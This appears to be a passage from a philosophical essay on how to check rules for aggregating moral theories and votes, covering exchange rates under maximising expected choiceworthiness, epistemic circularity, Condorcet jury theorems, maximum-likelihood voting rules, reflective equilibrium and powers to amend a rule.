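(n_i + λ/m) / (n + λ),

where λ is zero or more, and a higher λ means more caution in learning from experience. After 7 red balls and 3 black ones, a λ of 0 gives the next ball a 70% chance of being red, and a λ of 10 gives it 60%.

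Lewis measured accuracy by squared errors, as Carnap had done, and proved that exactly one value of λ is immodest for any given sample. Requiring immodesty therefore selects a single method for each sample. But if all the balls so far have been red, that value is 0, and someone using this method would be certain after a single red ball that the next one was red too. Lewis thought this plainly unreasonable. He kept the requirement of immodesty and concluded that something else had to change, preferably the measure of accuracy.

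Exchange rates are in a worse position than Carnap's methods, because Lewis's test eliminates all but one of those methods but does not eliminate any exchange rate. A decision-maker who wonders whether another rate would give better results over the next year has to add up the results across theories, and this takes an exchange rate. In the running example, MEC chooses B at a k of 1 and A at a k of 1.085, so a person using either rate will calculate that someone using the other loses value with every decision. MEC always picks the option with the highest total at the exchange rate it uses, so a person who compares rates using their own will never find that another does better.

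### Perception and surprise

A defender of MEC could reply that nearly everything people rely on has this problem. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asks whether anyone can justify believing that a source of belief, such as perception, is reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* defines an argument as epistemically circular if it defends a source of belief with premises that come from that source.

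Lynch and Silva (2016), in *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*, discuss an argument from perception's track record. A person's experience has often indicated that something was the case, and it was, so her perception is probably reliable. But she knows it was the case only because she perceived it.

Alston nevertheless thought that such an argument could justify its conclusion. In his view, a person who sees a cup on the table can be justified in believing it is there without first showing that perception is reliable. She can then use many such beliefs as premises. But he conceded that circular arguments do not separate reliable sources from unreliable ones. Lynch and Silva add that these arguments cannot rationally persuade a doubter, who will reject the premises for the same reason as the conclusion. Lammenranta argues in *Circularity and Stability* that neither checking whether people's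 beliefs fit together nor Alston's later appeal to practical rationality assesses our sources of belief from outside.

If nobody can prove that perception is reliable without using it, a circular defence alone seems a poor reason to reject a rule such as an exchange rate. But perception, unlike an exchange rate, can fail a test even when the test itself relies on perception. A person who reaches for a cup may discover, using perception, that nothing is there. People also use perception to check whether predictions have come true, as a review of Alston's work published on the website Internet Infidels points out.

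Inductive methods can also be tested against outcomes. *Tracking Track Records*, by Lipton, observes that people often judge these methods by their track records. A gambler who believes that whatever has happened often is unlikely to happen again can defend this method by its own standards, since it has nearly always failed and so should be about to succeed. He will still get the next result wrong and lose his money.

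An exchange rate makes no predictions, so nothing comparable can happen to someone who uses the wrong one. Suppose Alice uses a k of 1 to choose between the restaurant and the bed nets, and buys the nets. If she later discovered that they tore within a month, that would correct her beliefs about nets, and so the values that her theories assign to buying them. It would not bear on how many of one theory's units equal one of the other's. If she reviews her decisions after ten years, she will find that she always chose the option with the highest expected total. She would find the same if she had used any other value of k, because following MEC guarantees it.

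Alice might be shocked by what her rule requires, but the shock would come from her own judgement about the case, not from the rule's record. Working out the consequences of a rule can also be surprising, as Gustafsson found with My Favourite Theory. This second kind of surprise shows that a rule is incoherent, but a fixed exchange rate does not produce it.

This may leave aggregation worse off than perception, depending on whether there is a correct exchange rate between theories. If Riedener is right that comparisons between theories are the product of reasonable deliberation, there is no further fact that the outputs fail to show. If there is a correct rate, a person could be wrong about it her whole life without any sign of the error in her decisions.

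The four-premise argument fails as a claim about all rules, since outputs can show that a rule cycles, violates the Pareto condition or leads to plans that are worse on every theory. It does hold when someone's credences are settled and she adds up her theories' values at a constant positive exchange rate. No collection of her choices, however large, can then show by itself that the rate is wrong, even if the rate is extreme. If the rate k were 1,000, a credence of only 1% in T1 would make her rank A, B and C exactly as T1 does, and her choices would still pass every structural test that they pass when k is 1.

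## Checks that come from outside the rule

Evidence against a constant exchange rate has to come from outside the decision-maker's own record. She could test her rule on questions whose answers she already knows, or compare its results with her firmest judgements. She could also check whether other rules give the same results, or let other people overrule it.

### Questions with known answers

Condorcet's jury theorem applies to questions that have a true answer. Suppose three jurors vote independently on whether a defendant is guilty, and each has a 0.6 chance of being right. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648, which is higher than any single juror's 0.6. If each juror has only a 0.4 chance of being right, the majority is right with probability 0.352,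 which is lower than any single juror's chance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adding more jurors like these pushes the chance of a correct verdict towards zero.

Settled cases can show how reliable jurors are, but independence is a bigger problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot does not make jurors independent, because they have all heard the same witnesses. A researcher could allow for this by comparing only trials with similar evidence, but some of those trials will feature convincing liars, and most jurors will get them wrong. So jurors may be reliable across all trials, but independent only within each group of similar trials. A revised version of the theorem takes this into account and reaches a weaker conclusion. If the shared evidence supports the correct verdict in 80% of trials and misleads jurors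 in the rest, a very large jury is right about 80% of the time.

Known answers can also settle how much weight each voter should get, because they show how often each has been right. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, imagines a central bank with two members who have been right about inflation 90% of the time and three who have been right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the best rule is a weighted majority that gives a member with reliability p a weight of log(p / (1 − p)). Each of the two better forecasters then gets about 5.4 times the weight of each of the others. Nobody has a record like this for utilitarianism or Kant's ethics, so a person's credences in them rest on arguments and intuitions.

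With three or more options, the best rule depends on how people make mistakes. Suppose A, B and C are policies for reducing crime. The five people in the running example all want the policy that reduces crime the most, but disagree about which one that is. Three rank A over B over C, and two rank B over C over A. Following Condorcet, suppose that each person has the same chance p, above one half, of judging any pair of policies correctly, and that all these judgements are independent.

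The five ballots contain 15 judgements about pairs. The ranking A over B over C agrees with 11 of them, B over A over C with 10, and B over C over A with 9. The other three rankings agree with 6 or fewer. Each extra agreement makes the ballots p / (1 − p) times as probable, so A over B over C is the most likely ranking whatever the value of p. This is called the maximum-likelihood estimate, and the rule that picks the ranking with the most agreements is the Kemeny rule.

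The policy most likely to be best can be a different one. If all six rankings were equally likely before the vote, the chances are:

| Chance of judging a pair correctly | A is best | B is best | C is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 40% | 44% | 16% |
| 70% | 62% | 37% | 1% |

When people are only slightly better than chance, B is ahead because it comes first in two fairly likely rankings, while A comes first in only one. The lead changes when p is about 59.4%. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, pointed out that the Borda count sometimes gives a better estimate of the best option than majority rule does. Condorcet was therefore not strictly right that an option that beats all the others by a majority is the most likely to be best. *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (2012) gives Young's general result that the Borda winner is most likely to be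 best whenever people make enough mistakes. The dispute between majority rule and the Borda count now depends on how well people judge crime policies, which somebody could investigate.

Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, ask which errors by voters would justify a given voting rule. With three options, the Borda count finds the most likely winner if people rank the best option first, second and last with probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Plurality voting does so if the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. On the first assumption, the five ballots are twice as probable if B is best as if A is, and on the second they are twice as probable if A is best. The main difference between the assumptions is how often people rank the best option last, which is 14% of the time on the first and 25% on the second.

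Some voting rules can't be maximum-likelihood estimates of the correct winner under any model in which people err independently and in the same way. Under such a model, if the same candidate is the most likely winner given each of two sets of ballots, that candidate should also be the most likely winner given the combined ballots. Conitzer and Sandholm show that ranked choice voting can elect the same candidate in two districts but a different one when officials count the ballots together. So it can't be a maximum-likelihood estimate of the winner, though it can be one of the whole ranking. If errors don't have to be independent, every rule can be a maximum-likelihood estimate of the winner, because a theorist can stipulate that people never cast the ballots on which the rule goes wrong. A model that fits a rule is therefore evidence for the rule only if it describes how people actually err.

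In *Better Human Computation Through Principled Voting*, Mao, Procaccia and Chen (2013) compared voting rules on tasks with known answers. They paid online workers to rank four sliding puzzles by the number of moves needed to solve them, or four pictures by the number of dots, then applied several rules to the rankings of random groups of ten. Plurality voting had consistently been the worst rule for finding the top option in simulations with two standard models of error, but with real people it did much better, and the Borda count was among the worst. For ordering all four items, however, the Borda count did about as well as a much more complicated statistical method, while plurality voting did badly.

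These results are good evidence about puzzles and dots, but weaker evidence about anything else. They also show that a plausible model of error can wrongly predict which rule will perform best. Using them to choose a rule for a parliament would require assuming that legislators misjudge taxes in the way that workers misjudge dots. *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (2021) mentions attempts to design rules that find the truth under a family of error models. This makes the choice of model less important, but someone still has to choose the family. There are no solved cases to start from when setting the exchange rate between two moral theories.

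### Judgements about cases

When a rule can't be tested independently, people often check it against their firm beliefs about particular cases. John Rawls used the term "reflective equilibrium" for the state someone reaches by adjusting her principles and judgements until they fit together. A person who likes My Favourite Theory but is sure that Susan should split the drug between her two patients can drop the rule. Someone who has only a faint intuition about Susan's case and finds the rule very convincing can drop the intuition instead.

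An obvious objection is that the rule already takes these judgements into account, so using them as evidence against it would be double-counting, as it was for the critic of MEC who thinks eating meat is fine. If every moral judgement is evidence for or against some moral theory, none seems to be left for testing the rule.

Susan's case answers this objection. Both theories she finds credible imply that splitting the drug is wrong, so the judgement that she should split it was not counted as support for either. It is a judgement about what to do when the theories disagree and the stakes are uneven, so it can count against a rule without also counting in favour of one of the theories.

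One way to tell the two kinds of judgement apart is to keep the numbers in an example and change what it is about. If we replace Susan's drug with a research grant that she could divide between two projects, with the same values at stake, splitting still looks sensible. But the meat-eater's judgement will probably disappear once the example is no longer about meat, which suggests that the judgement was about meat and that her credences already reflect it.

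Condorcet's best-known attack on the Borda count passes this test, since he had no interest in the candidates. Young gives his example, in which 81 people vote on Peter, Paul and Jack:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Peter | Paul | Jack |
| 1 | Peter | Jack | Paul |
| 29 | Paul | Peter | Jack |
| 10 | Paul | Jack | Peter |
| 10 | Jack | Peter | Paul |
| 1 | Jack | Paul | Peter |

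Peter beats Paul by 41 to 40 and Jack by 60 to 21, but Paul wins the Borda count by 109 to 101. Condorcet considered this absurd. He blamed the Borda count for using comparisons with Jack to judge between Peter and Paul.

But the same ballots also support a judgement against majority rule. Ten of the voters who rank Peter over Paul over Jack, the ten who rank Paul over Jack over Peter and the ten who rank Jack over Peter over Paul form a cycle. Each candidate is first on ten of these ballots, second on ten and third on ten, so together the ballots seem to give no reason to prefer anyone. Three more ballots, one of each remaining kind, form a cycle in the opposite direction and are balanced in the same way. Without these 33 ballots, 28 people rank Paul over Peter over Jack and 20 rank Peter over Paul over Jack, so Paul wins by a clear majority. It seems odd that adding balanced ballots should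 make Peter the winner.

A person who finds both judgements compelling has to give one of them up, and she can only go by which she is more sure of. Two reasonable people could easily decide differently and each reach reflective equilibrium. The method is much more useful for rejecting rules that almost nobody can accept, such as one that gives a car repair more weight than a killing, than for choosing between rules that differ slightly. In the running example, the winner changes when k is about 1.026, and nobody has a firm judgement about a case that would separate a k of 1 from a k of 1.05.

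The judgements also have to be reasonably independent of the rule. Judgements that a person formed before she adopted the rule, or that people who never adopted it also hold, are better evidence than those she formed after following it for twenty years.

### Agreement across rules

Someone who can't decide between several plausible rules can act when the rules agree and treat disagreement as a warning. In the running example, majority rule and the Borda count both put C last but disagree about A and B. So the group can safely rule out C, but should not present either A or B as simply what the five people want. A committee can run its ballots through several rules in a few minutes to find which decisions need more thought.

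How often the rules agree depends on who picks them. Suppose someone adds a rule that elects the option with the fewest first places, which is C. Every option is then elected by at least one rule, so none can be ruled out. Most people would exclude that rule because it violates the Pareto condition, but other cases are harder. If a person considers any exchange rate between 1.03 and 2 plausible, A wins throughout the range. If she lowers the bottom of the range to 1, A no longer wins at every rate, and she learns only that the answer depends on the rate.

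Counting how many rules favour each option can mislead, since rules, like jurors, may agree because they share a source. For example, three of the four normalisation methods that selected B earlier were bound to agree, so their results are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. If several methods all assume that theories with equal credence should have equal influence, their agreement is no evidence for that assumption.

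The group also needs a default for when the rules disagree. Suppose C is what happens if the five people do nothing. Majority rule and the Borda count both rank A and B above C, so the group moves to whichever of the two someone proposes first. It then stays there because the rules disagree about switching to the other. The outcome depends on the order of the proposals, as it did in Condorcet's cycle. The group could avoid this by waiting until the rules agree on a single best option, but then it is stuck with C, even though all five people prefer B to C. Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should hold back where people's wishes conflict has the same difficulty, because holding back suits some people better than others.

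In *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) propose a method that divides the voters at random into two groups, applies each candidate rule to both groups, and picks the rule whose two rankings differ least on average. Peer review partly inspired the method. When NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, had two panels review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021, the panels disagreed about more than half of the accepted papers.

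The method does not assume that a true ranking exists. Berker and colleagues think that assumption may be a mistake where people have legitimate differences of opinion. When they simulated voters who were trying to find a true ranking, the method picked the maximum-likelihood rule where it could. This makes it a good way to find out whether a result depends on who happened to vote. But a rule can be consistent and still wrong. A rule that returned the same ranking whatever the ballots would be perfectly consistent, so Berker and colleagues consider only rules that treat all options and all voters alike. They also count a tie as half a disagreement, because otherwise a rule could appear consistent by ranking all options equal. Someone still has to choose the candidate rules and decide how to measure the difference between two rankings.

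The method suits reviewers because other people could have reviewed the same papers, and comparing the two groups shows what might have happened if they had. It is harder to apply to someone who is unsure about two moral theories, T1 and T2, because the theories are not a sample from a larger population. Putting one in each group would only show that they disagree.

### A separate power to amend

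People who live with a rule's results can object to them. If their objection enters the calculation as one more preference, that same rule determines how much it counts. Suppose the five people settle everything by majority rule, and the same two have lost a hundred decisions in a row by three votes to two. If they complain that the rule is unfair and the group votes on the complaint, they lose three to two again.

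A decision-maker using MEC can absorb an objection in a similar way. Suppose she uses an exchange rate of 2, and a friend protests that this exaggerates the stakes under T1. She treats the protest as evidence for T2 and raises her credence in it from 0.4 to 0.42. A still wins, by 23.2 to 16.52. But her friend was objecting to the exchange rate, not arguing for T2, and she has left the rate at 2.

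A separate power to amend avoids this because the people who hold it can change the rule without first winning under it. But they need a procedure of their own. Suppose each of the five people has a 60% chance of judging correctly whether a rule is bad, and they judge independently. The chance that they replace the rule depends on how many of them must agree:

| Votes needed to replace the rule | Chance of replacing a bad rule | Chance of replacing a good rule |
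|---|---|---|
| One, so that each person has a veto over the rule | 99.0% | 92.2% |
| Three | 68.3% | 31.7% |
| Five | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Letting any one member veto a rule removes nearly every bad rule but also nearly every good one, while requiring unanimity to remove a rule protects both. Young finds the same pattern in criminal trials. If guilt and innocence are equally likely and twelve jurors are each right 60% of the time, requiring a unanimous vote to convict gives the right verdict only slightly more than half the time. The table doesn't show which mistake is worse, so a group designing an amendment procedure has to decide that itself, as courts do with false convictions and false acquittals.

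The best case for keeping the power to change the rule is that it lets people act on what they learn later, so nobody has to know the correct rule in advance. If a rule hurts people in a way its designers had not imagined, those people can report the harm even if the rule has no input for it. A group that replaces a bad rule after ten decisions also loses less than one that is stuck with it for a hundred. People who disagree about majority rule and the Borda count may still agree that three of the five should be able to change the rule.

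Critics can answer that this only moves the commitment, because someone still has to decide who may object, how to record their objections and how many are enough. These are Baum's three design decisions again. If people can also amend the amendment procedure, the regress over rules for choosing rules returns. The power to amend also may not help the people who need it most. If a change needs three votes, the three people who benefit from majority rule can keep it for ever. If it needs only two, the other two people can replace majority rule with the Borda count, but the three can then change it back, and so on.

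The critics are right that a commitment remains, but some commitments are easier to correct than others. Fixing k at 1.085 settles every later decision between T1 and T2, whatever anyone learns. Letting three people out of five change the rule leaves most of those decisions open. Whether that is an improvement depends on how well those people judge. The table assumes that each person is right more often than not and that their judgments are independent. If each were right only 40% of the time, a majority would replace good rules more often than bad ones. Independence is doubtful if the same people have all lived under the rule and heard the same arguments for it.

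### Whether there is anything to get wrong

A table of correct and mistaken amendments makes sense only if rules can be good or bad independently of what the five people decide. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann call the existence of an objectively correct option the main metaphysical assumption of such theorems. This assumption is uncontroversial for a jury, because the defendant either committed the crime or didn't, but whether there is an objectively correct exchange rate is part of the dispute.

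Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes about them. If they are right, and claims about exchange rates are among those truths, all four checks can provide evidence about a fact, though it is often weak. But a moral realist does not have to be a realist about aggregation. Someone who agrees with Weatherson, for instance, can believe that one theory is true without believing there is a correct way to combine it with the false ones.

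Anti-realists deny that there are moral truths of this kind, but they can still say a rule has gone wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a constructivist, who thinks people create moral facts, can use jury theorems if society has created the relevant facts before the vote. Suppose an office has agreed that its drinks should please as many people as possible. If its voting rule selects coffee when most people want tea, the rule has failed by the office's own standard. If the office had agreed only that the right drink is whatever the rule selects, no result could be a mistake.

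Some disputes about whether a correct answer exists may actually be about which question people are asking. In a presidential election, for example, voters might be trying to identify the candidate who would best promote the public good or the one who would best satisfy citizens' preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this kind of ambiguity is often the real problem in politics. A group that settles which question it is asking may find that the question has a correct answer.

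People can sometimes choose a rule without settling the dispute about realism. Young distinguishes "rationalists", who see votes as attempts to find the right answer, from "relativists", who see them as conflicting values that call for a fair compromise. He argues that under suitable conditions both should use the Kemeny rule, because it finds the ranking most likely to be correct and is also a reasonable compromise. But his argument does not cover every case. If the five people's votes are judgements about crime, and each person is right about a pair of policies 55% of the time, B is the policy most likely to be best, even though a majority ranks A above it. A relativist has no reason to care about that calculation, because she does not see the votes as estimates of anything.

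Even if no fact settles the exchange rate, people can still make mistakes. Someone who follows a plan that every theory she believes possible ranks below another plan is mistaken by all of her own standards. She also makes a mistake if she uses a k of 1 but would reject it after thinking carefully about what it implies. But if two people settle on different rates after careful thought, and no fact favours either rate, neither is mistaken. If they have to act together, they need a compromise, and more evidence about k won't help them find one. The percentages in the table of amendments would not apply to them either, and the reason for letting the two people change the rule would be that they have to live with it.
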